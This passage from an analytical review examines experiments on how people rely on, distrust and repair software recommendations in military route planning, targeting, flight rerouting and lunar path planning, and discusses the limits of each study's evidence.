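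Several researchers have studied conflicting advice with Convoy Leader, a computer task in which participants choose one of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map shows where roadside bombs have gone off and where insurgents are active. This information supports one route, while a human intelligence officer recommends another. Neither source supports the third.

Lyons and Stokes, in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, ran the task with 40 people. Pearson and colleagues report that participants relied more on the automated tool when the risk was higher. This is one of the few results suggesting that people rely more on machines in dangerous situations. But Pearson and colleagues criticise the experiment because its sample was small and the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent between trials, which could have made him seem unreliable.

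Pearson and colleagues gave the task to 126 students in 2016 and got different results. Students who saw the situation as riskier trusted the human officer more, but did not trust the map any more or less. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. The study measured trust, not reliance, so it does not directly contradict the earlier result. It also did not vary the risk or the workload, so students may have found the task harder because they distrusted the map, rather than the other way round.

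Military experience may matter more than either. *Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students with 29 members of special operations forces (average age 38). A significantly higher proportion of the soldiers chose the route that neither the map nor the officer had recommended. The soldiers were somewhat less likely than the students to take the map's route, but that difference could easily be chance. They also reported a lower workload and reportedly saw less risk. The risk comparison is doubtful because the students appear to be the same ones that Pearson and colleagues tested, yet the two papers give different averages for their perceived risk.

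The comparison did not score any route as correct, so it cannot show whether the soldiers relied too little on the two advisers. Their long experience of convoys may have helped them see dangers that a count of past bombs misses. They may also have been overconfident. With 29 soldiers making one decision each, the study shows that experienced people can behave differently from students, but not whether they choose better routes.

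The experiment is also a weak test of reliance on a machine's recommendation, because the only recommendation was a map showing fewer bombs on one route. Someone who picked that route might have been following the machine or just reading the map sensibly.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers designed the tasks.

| Experiment | When advice arrived | What participants could check | Was there a right answer? |
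|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | After their own answer | The picture of the aircraft, in easier rounds | Yes |
| Shereshevsky and co-researchers | With the proposed strike | Only the intelligence provided | Not in the reported comparison |
| Dobos and colleagues | During the video | The video itself | Yes |
| Pearson and colleagues | Before the choice of route | The map and the officer's account | Not in the reported results |

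The cadets answered before they saw any advice, so their 8.3 percent is probably lower than it would be for officers who see the recommendation first. Researchers could check this by giving half of the participants the advice before the picture.

The experiments also differ in what following the advice meant. In the Israeli experiments it meant approving an attack, so a cautious person would tend to reject advice from any source. The comparison with human analysts controls for this general caution, since participants faced the same choice in both cases. It does not show whether they distrusted the machine in general or only when it recommended killing someone. If they would readily accept software's advice to call off a strike, their distrust would be a kind of safety margin. Lethal stakes do not always make people hesitate to attack. In the Australian experiment, holding fire could get colleagues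 killed, and the trainees shot far too often.

Participants need a machine less when they can see the evidence themselves, as the gunner could with the man's hands and the cadets could with the wing. A staff officer with a list of coordinates may have no recent enough photograph, or too little time to check one. We can therefore learn little about her work from the results for gunners and aircraft spotters. The Israeli replica is a better guide to headquarters work, but its published results don't separate good approvals from bad ones.

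The quality of the advice also matters. In the aircraft experiments it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing when a question has two possible answers. Participants got no feedback in the real rounds, so they couldn't be certain of this, but some may have noticed the algorithm contradicting what they could plainly see. Real software is usually much better, and an officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row is in a very different position from a cadet who has seen four, two of them wrong. Complacency tends to set in when the advice is usually good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

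Nobody in these experiments faced real consequences either, and it is hard to say how that biases the results. Fear of killing the wrong person might make an officer check the machine's advice more carefully, but exhaustion, a commander demanding more targets and the knowledge that others share the blame might make him check it less. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for any of these pressures to build up.

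Orders may affect how much military users rely on machine advice more than psychology does. Kahn and colleagues point out that an officer who approves nearly everything because his unit's procedures require him to trust the software is not showing automation bias, even if the results are just as bad. They similarly interpret the reports about Lavender as reflecting the error rates that commanders had accepted. They suggest studying the effect of such procedures through laboratory experiments with teams. The experiments described here all tested individuals who were free to reject the machine's advice.

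None of the experiments properly tested errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, where the cadets could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice. The Australian clips without labels did not test for these errors either, because a trainee who sees no labels anywhere knows he has to look for himself. A better test would label the vehicle and the building correctly but leave out the rifle. Omission errors could be common in the field even though these experiments did not detect them.

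### What would show over-reliance in the field

An army could test whether officers rely too much on machine recommendations by planting faulty ones without telling the officers which they are. This would give much better evidence than a high approval rate or quick approvals, which don't prove over-reliance because the recommendations may be good and somebody else may already have checked them. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see. An army could add targets it knows to be wrong to the lists its staff review in exercises. It could do the same with live lists only if it had a very reliable way to remove the wrong targets before anyone acted on them.

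Such a study would still need a comparison group of other officers who see the same files but no recommendations. If that group also chose most of the planted targets, the main problem would be the files, not the software. The study could test for under-reliance in the same way by including sound recommendations that officers would probably miss on their own.

Ordinary records could provide an easier check on whether officers follow advice too readily. If the enemy starts using better decoys and the share of sound recommendations falls from 90 percent to 60, but officers still approve 90 percent, they are not noticing the change. This method, too, would work better for convoy routes and reconnaissance than for strikes.

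To test for omission errors, the organisers of an exercise could turn off one warning that staff are used to receiving, such as an alert that a building's database entry is ten years old, but leave the date visible in the file. They would then count how many officers noticed the date and compare the result with that of a group that had never had the warning.

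## Does distrusting a faulty recommendation protect the plan?

A planner who distrusts a recommendation still has to work out what is wrong with it and find something better. Distrust gives her a reason to look, but it doesn't make her better at planning. The chance of a good final plan after a faulty recommendation, f, is roughly the chance that she rejects the faulty plan multiplied by the chance that she then finds a good one. Suppose planners reject 90 percent of faulty plans but find a good replacement only half the time, so that f is 0.45. Rejecting every faulty plan would raise f only to 0.50. Finding good replacements 80 percent of the time instead would raise it to 0.72. Extra suspicion also makes planners reject some good plans, which lowers s.

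### Correcting the bots' truck routes

Frame and colleagues, whose truck-routing rules the valley example borrows, tested this directly. They recruited 247 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant worked through four maps showing what deliveries in each region would earn. Each map came with a plan from a different "bot". Participants acted as quality control, keeping or changing the plan so that the trucks would earn as much as possible. After each map, they rated how much they trusted that bot.

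The bots' plans were worth 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent of the best possible total. The researchers designed the faulty plans to look plausible but have problems that a careful novice could spot and fix.

Participants noticed that some bots were less accurate. They trusted the perfect bot more than the 40 percent one, and when they ranked all four, their favourites had been more accurate than the two they ranked last. But their final plans were significantly worse with any of the three imperfect bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues conclude that detecting and distrusting a bad plan does not stop it from making the final plan worse, possibly because people anchor on what the bot proposed.

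The effects were small. The bots' accuracy explained about 8 percent of the variation in plan scores and 4 percent of the variation in trust. The link with plan scores also faded as people went on:

| Map, in order | Variation in plan scores explained by the bot's accuracy | Variation in trust explained by the bot's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 1% (not significant) | 2% |
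| 4 | 0.3% (not significant) | 1.5% |

Trust in all the bots declined after the first map, so Frame and colleagues suggest that people came to rely on them less. If so, relying less did not improve their plans overall. Average scores stayed between 72.5 and 76.9 percent on all four maps, with no significant differences. They may have lost about as much by changing good plans as they gained by avoiding bad ones. The fading could also be due to chance, since even the drop from 3.9 to 0.3 percent is not large for a sample of this size.

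People who called themselves familiar with algorithms made worse plans (r = −0.337) and trusted the bots more (r = 0.247). Familiarity explained about 11 percent of the variation in plan scores, more than the bots' accuracy did. The pattern was similar for people who said they knew about route planning. Frame and colleagues think these participants may have trusted the bots too much. Some people may instead have hurried through the study and ticked high numbers on every question, which would also produce high familiarity, high trust and poor plans. The researchers screened participants for data quality, but screening rarely catches everyone. If misplaced trust were the cause, people who reported high familiarity should have done well with the perfect bot, but the published results don't show whether they did.

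The experiment also varied how the algorithm was explained. Before starting, each participant received no explanation, a written description, a flowchart, or example tables with notes on each step. Frame and colleagues had predicted that more detailed explanations would raise trust, but they report only which ones people liked and understood. When participants saw all three explanations at the end, 40 percent ranked the written description first. In their comments, however, the annotated tables were the most popular, with about the same share, and people found the flowchart hardest to understand.

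None of this shows whether the explanations helped anyone repair a plan. They might even have made repairs less likely, because they described how to calculate the best routes, which three of the four bots had failed to do. A participant who believed the description therefore had a reason to trust a faulty plan.

### Is a flawed aid worse than none?

Frame and colleagues also conclude that software well short of 100 percent accuracy may harm performance, and that its makers should improve it before anyone uses it for decisions. Their experiment shows that people do worse after a faulty plan than after a perfect one (f is lower than s). To show harm, it would have to show that they do worse than people working alone (f is lower than h), but it did not measure h because every participant received a plan for every map. The faulty bots probably helped on average if people working alone would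 have reached 60 percent of the best total, and probably hurt if they would have reached 90 percent.

A perfect plan is also a very demanding comparison, because anyone who leaves it alone gets full marks.

"Accuracy" also has an unusual meaning here. The 80 percent bot produced a plan worth 80 percent of the best one, so it was wrong every time if only the best plan counts as good. The result is therefore weak evidence about software that gives the best plan in 80 cases out of 100, which is what r measures in the break-even rule.

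Going by the published averages, a participant who accepted every plan unread would have scored 70 percent on average, assuming that each bot appeared equally often and that the researchers scored people and bots in the same way. The real participants averaged about 75 percent, so their checking gained about five percentage points overall.

People must also have made some of the perfect plans worse. If everyone had left those plans alone, they would have scored 100 percent on them and about 67 percent on the rest. That 33-point gap would have explained more than 8 percent of the variation in scores, however widely the scores were spread. So people probably protected the plans only partly, raising the faulty ones from an average of 60 percent to above 67 percent but spoiling some of the perfect ones.

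### Anchoring or the work of repair

Anchoring may explain why the repairs fell short, though the results don't fit that explanation especially well. If people stayed close to whatever the bot proposed, they should have done much worse with the 40 percent bot than with the 80 percent one. Frame and colleagues report no significant difference among the three imperfect bots. They could have missed a modest difference, but people may also have largely set the bad plans aside and done as well as they could alone.

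Repairing a plan can also be hard, even for someone with no attachment to it. The valley planner cannot improve the 41-point plan by moving one drone at a time, even if she is sure it is poor. She might have found the best plan if she had started from an empty map. The truck maps had three types of truck and more regions to consider, and online workers had little reason to spend another 15 minutes looking for a better route.

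An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group a faulty plan already drawn on the map, showing a second group the same plan and then clearing it, and giving a third group no plan. If the second group did as well as the third, the main difficulty would be repairing the drawn plan. If the second group did worse than the third, seeing the bad plan would be enough to impair people's planning. Logging each change would also help, because planners who stop after one adjustment have a different problem from those who try many and undo them all.

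### Pilots who looked at alternatives

An older experiment did include a group without recommendations. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten drew their own routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and altitude. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met their limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten received a recommended route as soon as each case began, and could use the other tools to check or replace it.

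The researchers chose one of the four cases because they knew the software would handle it badly. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow together. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this recommendation chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a recommendation and one of the ten who drew their own routes.

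If any other route counts as good, f was 0.6 for the pilots with automatic recommendations and h was 0.9 for the unaided pilots. This definition favors the unaided group, because one of its members flew all the way around the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than a sensible western route needed. The groups were so small that chance could easily produce a difference of one against four.

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic recommendations had worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own. One of the ten sketched a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third. He went back to the bad eastern route the computer had recommended, though he said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western one. He had found an alternative but held it to a stricter standard than the recommendation.

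A pilot who had no recommendation made the same mistake for a different reason. He chose each leg separately to avoid the nearest storm, and ended up with a route between the two severe ones. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation to guide the design of such software.

In an easier case, the computer's route was acceptable but passed close to a storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get the computer's route, 18 took it, mostly after looking at it on a map of the whole country. The ten pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in to choose each leg. At that scale they saw how close the storm was and began to ask what would happen if it moved, and six of them planned routes farther from it. They were doubting the forecast, which is more useful than doubting the software in general because the pilot knows where to look for a problem.

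The recommendations also helped. When winds made the northern route clearly better, all ten pilots with automatic recommendations took it, but only six of the ten who drew their own routes did. The other four chose southern routes that used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that a good recommendation in that case raised the chance of a good route by 0.4, while the faulty one in the thunderstorm case lowered it by 0.3. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, recommendations would help overall as long as more than about 43 percent were good. But squeezing between severe storms is far worse than wasting some fuel. If it were ten times as bad, about 88 percent of recommendations would have to be good. These figures come from ten pilots per group and two hand-picked cases, so they only illustrate how much the answer depends on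 the harm from the rare bad route.

A follow-up article, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), describes keeping a person in the loop as the typical "safety valve" for software whose designers could not foresee every situation. This safeguard worked six times out of ten for these pilots.

### Wrong advice about aircraft and targets

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that professional air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. With imperfect automation, controllers were appropriately more confident about working without it than those with reliable automation were, but their performance still fell significantly. This result puts f below s, as in the truck experiment, but does not by itself show that f is below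 h.

In another experiment published that year, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested 18 people on a simulated targeting task, in which they decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some versions of the software only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. When the software was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more if it made recommendations than if it only organised information. When it was wrong more often, its errors reduced accuracy in both cases.

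The submarine and air traffic experiments in the lumberjack debate did not include this comparison between recommending and informing. It suggests that f is lower after a faulty recommendation than after faulty information, at least when the software has a good record. The sample was small, but the finding casts doubt on the idea that making software more reliable will solve the problem on its own. Greater reliability raises r but may also lower f, because people have less practice at catching errors and less reason to expect them.

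### What people say and what they do

Trust questionnaires are popular because they are quick, and many researchers have used them as a stand-in for behaviour. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that had measured both trust and how often people used or agreed with automation. The average correlation between the two was 0.15, so differences in trust explained only about 2 percent of the differences in behaviour.

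The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, so trust may matter a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Noisy questionnaires would also pull the average down. The average compares different people, so it does not show what happens when one person's trust falls after they see the software make a mistake.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If the same holds when reliability falls, a commander who sees his staff's trust ratings fall sharply after a software fault should expect a much smaller drop in how much they use the system.

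In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. This makes sense for planning, where a staff officer may distrust the routing software but have even less confidence in her own ability to route 40 lorries before dawn. She will submit the software's plan, and she may well be right to. Lowering her trust in the software further would probably not change her decision.

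Trust may have more effect on whether people look for errors. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring of the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to watch it less. Distrust would then help raise f, since a planner can't repair a fault she never sees. But the average comes from two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

Military evidence on the gap between trust and behaviour is scarce. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated cockpit tasks to do at once: tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring systems. The aviators could hand any task to the automation at any time, and the software prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. They filled in one trust questionnaire beforehand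 and another after each five-minute trial.

Neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and neither did its reliability, which the researchers set at 70 percent in half the trials and 90 percent in the rest. Use did vary by task. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt overloaded.

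With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes may have been too short for them to tell 70 percent reliability from 90 percent. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators treated both as good enough. The aviators may have been right, because their scores rose the more they used the automation. The software carried out tasks instead of proposing plans, so the experiment gives no estimate of f, but it does suggest that f is likely to drop when planners are busy. If busy people accept prompts regardless of what they think of the software, a tired planner with three other jobs will probably accept a bad route that she would have questioned on a quiet day.

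The review *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) makes the broader claim that reported trust can fall without a matching fall in reliance. It bases this claim on six studies of AI advice, only one of which deliberately introduced errors and measured how people responded. In that experiment, reliance fell less than trust ratings did, and people still relied on the AI too much. In another of the six, describing a decision as risky affected what people said about the AI more than whether they followed it.

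The claim is plausible and fits the rest of the evidence, but six studies are a weak basis for a general rule. It is also hard to say how far reliance would have to fall to match a fall in trust, because a drop from six to four on a seven-point trust scale has no natural equivalent in the share of recommendations that people accept. If the software still performs better than its users despite its errors, they should continue to follow it most of the time. Fike and colleagues note that none of the six studies formally tested whether reliance tracked the system's actual performance.

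A single trust score is a poor guide to how people will use faulty software, even when trust falls as it should. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with software that warned of collisions. One unreliable version tended to miss dangers and the other tended to raise false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both, but people obeyed warnings more often with the version prone to misses, and were more willing to assume that all was well when no warning came with the version prone to false alarms.

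Both responses are sensible. Someone whose software gives false alarms should doubt its warnings, and someone whose software misses things should keep looking when it gives no warning. For a planner, f can therefore differ between kinds of fault. A staff that has seen the software flag safe roads as mined may become good at overruling false warnings, but no better at noticing a mined road that the software has marked as safe. Telling them to trust the software less would not tell them which kind of error to worry about.

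### Making a bad plan easier to replace

If trust is the wrong target, armed forces could do more good by making faulty plans easier to replace. The obvious tool is a button that asks the software for another plan, but the new plan can wrongly reassure the planner about the first. Suppose the planner in the valley suspects the 41-point plan and forbids the software to send the long-range drone to C-D-E. The quick method then picks the next richest three regions, D-E-F, adds A-B, and returns a plan worth 40. She would reasonably conclude that her suspicion was wrong and that 41 was the best available. An alternative is useful as a check only if it comes from a different method or a different part of the map. Layton and colleagues suggest something like this for pilots, with the computer showing the best route on each side of a storm and leaving the choice to them. They also warn that pilots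 might fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

Software could also show how much a plan could still improve. In the valley, the richest three adjoining regions are worth 27 points and the richest two 22, so no plan can score more than 49. A planner who sees that limit next to her score of 41 knows that she may be missing up to eight points, and that small adjustments may not be enough to gain them. The limit is not always reachable, though. The best plan here scores 47, and some planners would waste time trying to gain the last two points.

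Neither tool would help with bad data, such as the inflatable trucks in region D, because every plan and every ceiling would include the false value. Pointing the planner to the weak input is better in such cases, for instance by noting that D's value comes from a single photograph taken last week. For the Cheyenne flight, a warning that the recommended route ran close to a developing storm would have been more useful than a reminder that computers make mistakes.

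The aviator study suggests an easier measure, giving the person who checks the plan fewer other tasks. A headquarters that cannot spare anyone for this should assume a low f and use the break-even rule to decide whether the software is reliable enough to recommend plans at all.

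## What happens as planning tasks become more complex

Supporters of machine recommendations expect them to help most on complex tasks, because people plan worst there on their own. Critics expect them to do the most harm there, because staff cannot properly check a complicated plan. In the break-even rule, supporters think complexity lowers h, the chance of a good plan with no recommendation, while critics think it lowers f, the chance of a good plan after a faulty recommendation.

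Both can be right about the same task. Subtracting h from the chance of a good plan with the software gives the gain from using it:

r × (s − h) − (1 − r) × (h − f)

In the two hypothetical tasks used earlier to explain the rule, the chance of a good plan without a recommendation (h) was 0.75 for the simple task, routing supply trucks, and 0.60 for the complex one, planning an air operation. A good recommendation raised that chance to 0.95 (s) on both tasks, a gain of 0.20 on the simple task and 0.35 on the complex one. A faulty recommendation lowered it by the same amounts, to 0.55 and 0.25 (f).

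| Share of recommendations that are good (r) | Gain on the simple task | Gain on the complex task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.12 | +0.21 |
| 0.6 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

On both tasks, the software helps only if it is right more than half the time, but its effect, good or bad, is larger on the complex task.

On harder tasks, f can fall even if people reject faulty plans just as often, because a planner who rejects a faulty plan must then make her own, which is also harder. Suppose she rejects 80 percent of faulty plans on both the simple and the complex task, and then plans as well as she would alone. Her f is 0.60 on the simple task and 0.48 on the complex one.

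Difficulty can also change r, depending on what makes the task difficult. A program can compare the 6,006 plans for the longer valley about as reliably as the twelve for the short one, but it cannot calculate whether the vehicles in region A have driven away. Extra options should therefore reduce people's performance more than software's, while uncertainty can reduce both.

### Routes for two intelligence trucks

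Frame and colleagues ended their paper on the truck experiment by proposing to vary difficulty and complexity. Frame's later article, *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (*Military Psychology*, 2024), describes two experiments on planning routes for gathering intelligence, with scenarios of varying difficulty. Such routes are harder to plan when the locations differ more and when there are limits on when and how the trucks can collect information. New requests can also arrive after the trucks have set out.

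In one experiment, each map showed two paths, one for each of two trucks, and participants chose the best combined plan. Participants were more likely to adopt simpler strategies, or heuristics, when they used the decision support system (DSS), and those strategies led to better routes. In the other experiment, each map showed a single path, and participants picked the best two paths one after the other. In that experiment, the DSS directly improved their decisions and reduced the workload they reported.

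The format may explain why the software worked differently in the two cases. Someone choosing a pair from ten candidate routes has 45 possible pairs to compare, but if she picks one route at a time, she looks at only ten and then nine. A shortcut saves a lot of work when she has to judge whole pairs, and the software may have suggested one. Picking one route at a time already splits up the problem, so the software can help with each choice directly.

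Simple strategies don't always work, as the 41-point drone plan showed. The heuristics in the experiment evidently suited its maps. It is also hard to say how much the heuristics caused the improvement, because people chose their own strategies, and those who found a good shortcut may already have been better planners.

These results support using a DSS for route planning more directly than the truck experiment does, because they concern what the software adds, whereas the truck experiment concerns how people cope with bots of different quality. But they leave both predictions about complexity largely untested. The abstract gives one overall benefit for each experiment, without separating easy scenarios from hard ones. It also doesn't mention faulty recommendations, and a benefit from good advice can't show what happens when the advice is faulty.

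### Walking across the Moon

Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, measured more clearly how difficulty lowers h. They asked 27 people, mostly graduate students, to plan astronauts' walks across the Apollo 14 landing area. Each walk had to avoid obstacles and pass through a designated area. The aim was to keep to well-lit ground, since slopes are hard to see on the grey lunar surface, and the software penalized poor lighting.

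The easier version of this cost depended only on the sun's height relative to the slope. The harder version also depended on the direction of travel relative to the sun. Participants first drew whole routes themselves while the computer calculated the cost. Later they chose one point inside the designated area, and the computer found the lowest-cost route through it.

| Average cost above the cheapest possible route | Easier cost | Harder cost |
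|---|---|---|
| Participant drew the route | 4.9% | 15.5% |
| Computer drew the route through the participant's point | 0.24% | 0.25% |

The harder cost function tripled people's errors when they drew the route themselves but made no difference when the computer drew it. The benefit of automation therefore grew from about five percentage points to about 15, as supporters of automation would predict. People also finished about 80 seconds sooner on average with the computer's routes.

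All participants drew routes by hand first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Practice can't explain the larger errors with the harder cost function, because participants always worked with it after the easier one and should have been better prepared.

The results give some indirect support to the critics' prediction. After each route, participants answered questions about the situation, such as where the sun was or how the cost would change if it moved. When they had drawn the routes themselves, 81 percent answered at least three of four questions correctly, compared with 41 percent when the computer had drawn them. Someone who can't say where the sun is will probably not notice that the software has the wrong position for it. But the researchers did not compare this awareness between the two costs, so they did not show that it fell further on harder problems.

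Marquez and Cummings also describe automation bias among their participants, who seldom adjusted the computer's routes. That description may be too harsh, because the computer had already found the optimal path on each side of the chosen point, and adjusting it could only make it worse. Participants who wanted a better route had good reason to try a different point, and most of them did. The software's calculations were always right, so the experiment can't be used to estimate f.

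### More variables, smaller errors

A related experiment casts doubt on the idea that difficulty rises with the number of variables. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy gave 34 people four measures to minimise on similar lunar maps. From simplest to most complex, these were distance, walking time, energy used, and energy combined with lighting. The researchers expected people to do worse with each increase in complexity.

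Participants did best when minimizing distance, with routes about 3 percent above the minimum. They did worst with time, at 26 percent above, even though time depended only on distance and slope. With the most complex measure, they were only 6.5 percent above the minimum.

Cummings and colleagues think this happened because walking time was so sensitive to small changes in the route. In one example, a small adjustment changed walking time by 26 percent, while a larger adjustment to the same route changed a more complex cost by only 2.6 percent. People saw large jumps on the screen and spent longer making changes, without reliably finding the best route. This sensitivity would also have affected the scores, because two routes equally far from the best one on the map can have very different errors.

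Participants said afterwards that they had generally looked for the shortest route. This shortcut probably suited energy much better than time. Energy used is the rate of use multiplied by the time taken, and the rate falls when an astronaut slows down. Leaving out the extra effort of climbing, and treating the ground as nearly level, the experiment's formula for energy is

K × (0.661v + 0.115) × d / v = K × d × (0.661 + 0.115 / v)

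where d is distance, v is speed in metres per second, and K depends on the astronaut's mass. On the Apollo missions, walking speed typically ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 metres per second, depending on the slope. Slowing from the top of that range to the bottom makes a walk take four times as long, but raises this part of the energy cost by only about 29 percent. A person who picks the shortest route will therefore often do fairly well on energy and can do very badly on time. Earlier studies had found much the same: people are good at judging the shortest path by eye, but not at optimising other things.

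Everyone planned for distance first and then for increasingly complex costs, and this order may have helped them with the complex ones. In a pilot study, people who started with the harder costs did substantially worse. But practice cannot explain all of the results. Errors were smallest for distance even though it came first, and when participants later planned for time again, with a less accurate model, their routes were still 22 percent above the minimum.

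A commander who allowed recommendations only on plans with many variables would have withheld them on the walking-time task, where people needed the most help. Measuring h on the task itself avoids that mistake, and would also show where staff already plan well enough to do without recommendations.

### Adding a robot to the patrol

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory studied what happens when planners have more limits to keep track of. In *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* by Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), participants at a remote post guided a simulated team of soldiers on foot through a city. At each decision point the simulation paused and participants chose the next stretch of the route. The soldiers had to finish with at least five units of energy left. A further experiment added a robot, which had to finish with at least ten units each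 of battery and fuel.

People took longer to decide when they had the robot, whether they had a little information or a lot. A likely reason is that they had three limits to manage instead of one, although the robot also put more numbers on the screen, which gave them more to read. A deadline cannot explain the extra time, because the simulation paused for every decision.

Some participants saw only a map with the route segments coloured by difficulty. Others also saw the exact demands of each segment, and a third group got predictions as well. People with only the coloured map decided fastest. Those with the most information did not agree on which source was most useful, and many preferred sources that were unsuitable for completing the mission.

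People who took longer did not always plan better. In the robot experiment, among people with the most information, those who failed the mission had taken longer than those who succeeded. Among people with a low or medium amount of information, those who failed had taken no longer than those who succeeded. The slower people who failed may have been studying the wrong numbers, or they may have found the task harder. Either way, an army that measures how long officers spend on a recommendation can't assume that the slower ones are checking it well.

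### When the software's numbers are wrong

The Moon experiment also tested uncertainty separately from the number of variables. After the four ordinary tasks, participants planned again for time and for the most complex cost. This time, the researchers warned them that the software's cost models were inaccurate and gave them examples of how far its estimates differed from reality.

When participants planned routes by the most complex criterion, their average error rose from 6.5 to 10.5 percent. When they planned by time, where they had already been doing badly, the error did not change significantly. They were planning between the same points as before, although the researchers had rotated the maps to disguise this, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

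When the software's numbers were accurate, only 2 percent of submitted routes were worse than the participant's first attempt. When the numbers were inaccurate, 12 of the 34 participants made their routes worse, by 3 percent on average, when working with the most complex cost, and six made theirs worse, by 17 percent on average, when the cost was time. They knew the models were flawed but could not tell which changes were improvements.

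Changing a plan to see whether its score improves, as planners are commonly advised to do, works when the only difficulty is the number of options. When the score itself is uncertain, the test relies on the same software the planner is trying to check. In the thunderstorm experiment, pilots who looked closely at how the weather might develop had a better check, because it did not depend on the program's assumption that the forecast was right.

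In a trip-planning experiment published in 2024, Sara Salimzadeh, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju varied both complexity and uncertainty. On complex and uncertain trips, people relied on AI advice more but were worse at judging when they should. Their reported trust did not change significantly. These results are close to what critics of recommendations predict. They are also another reason not to use trust ratings to monitor reliance, since the ratings did not reflect the change. Planning a trip is much less demanding than planning an air operation, and mistakes are less serious, so the effect may not be the same size in air operations.

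### Thirty seconds to find a new route

A deadline can lower h even when the map stays the same. In 2002, Johnson, Ren and colleagues tested this by giving people between 20 and 125 seconds to replan an aircraft's route after a sudden change. The new route had to avoid threat areas and reach its targets on time with enough fuel. Some people had no help, while others started from a route that met all the requirements but was not the best available.

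According to Marquez and Cummings' review of the experiment, the suggested route helped most when people had less than 30 seconds. It helped less as they got more time, and at around one minute people did worse with more automation. They also made fewer changes to the route when the computer had done more of the work. Johnson and colleagues found that people were reluctant to change the suggested route even when they could have improved it considerably.

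The results when people had less than 30 seconds to plan are an exception to the usual worry about faulty advice. Every suggestion in the experiment was faulty if only the best route counts as good, yet people this short of time still did better with the suggestions than without them. A mediocre plan can be better than what a person manages in 20 seconds. When it is, f is higher than h if "good" means good enough to fly, and the software helps no matter how rarely it finds the best route. But this depends on the suggestion being safe, because a route through a missile battery would have been much worse than a slow or wasteful one.

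Johnson's group also tested routes that gave only partial help, either avoiding the hazards or meeting the time and fuel limits. People made more routing errors with these than with full help or no help. They have to work out which requirement a partial solution misses and fix it without breaking the other, and a short deadline leaves little time for that.

Time pressure can also make people ask for help more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match Tomahawk missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also favoured important missions, missiles likely to hit, and ships due back in port soon. The software could propose a full set of matches that met the equipment rules, but it was usually not the best set.

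Participants had five minutes to plan. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. This pressure doubled the odds that participants would call on the software more often (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds less than doubles the rate. If four in ten people would normally use the software, for example, doubling the odds would raise that to nearly six in ten.

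Boussemart and colleagues conclude that people use more automation under time pressure. But in the time-pressured version, participants also received new orders that reversed their priorities, which gave them a second planning problem. Someone who asks the software for one draft per problem would use it twice in that version and once in the version without time pressure, without relying on it more for each plan. A fairer test would reverse the priorities in both versions and give one group plenty of time to respond.

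Neither the quality of the plans nor the three most common sequences of actions changed significantly. With only 16 people in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either. Some participants refused to use the software because they knew its plans were not optimal, and these people seemed to struggle most with the new orders. Others said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best score in the high-pressure version accepted the software's plan as good enough and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

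That participant's approach worked because the software reliably followed the most important rules. He could assume that every missile had the right equipment and spend his 90 seconds on the priorities. The approach would have been a poor one if the software had sometimes assigned the wrong warhead.

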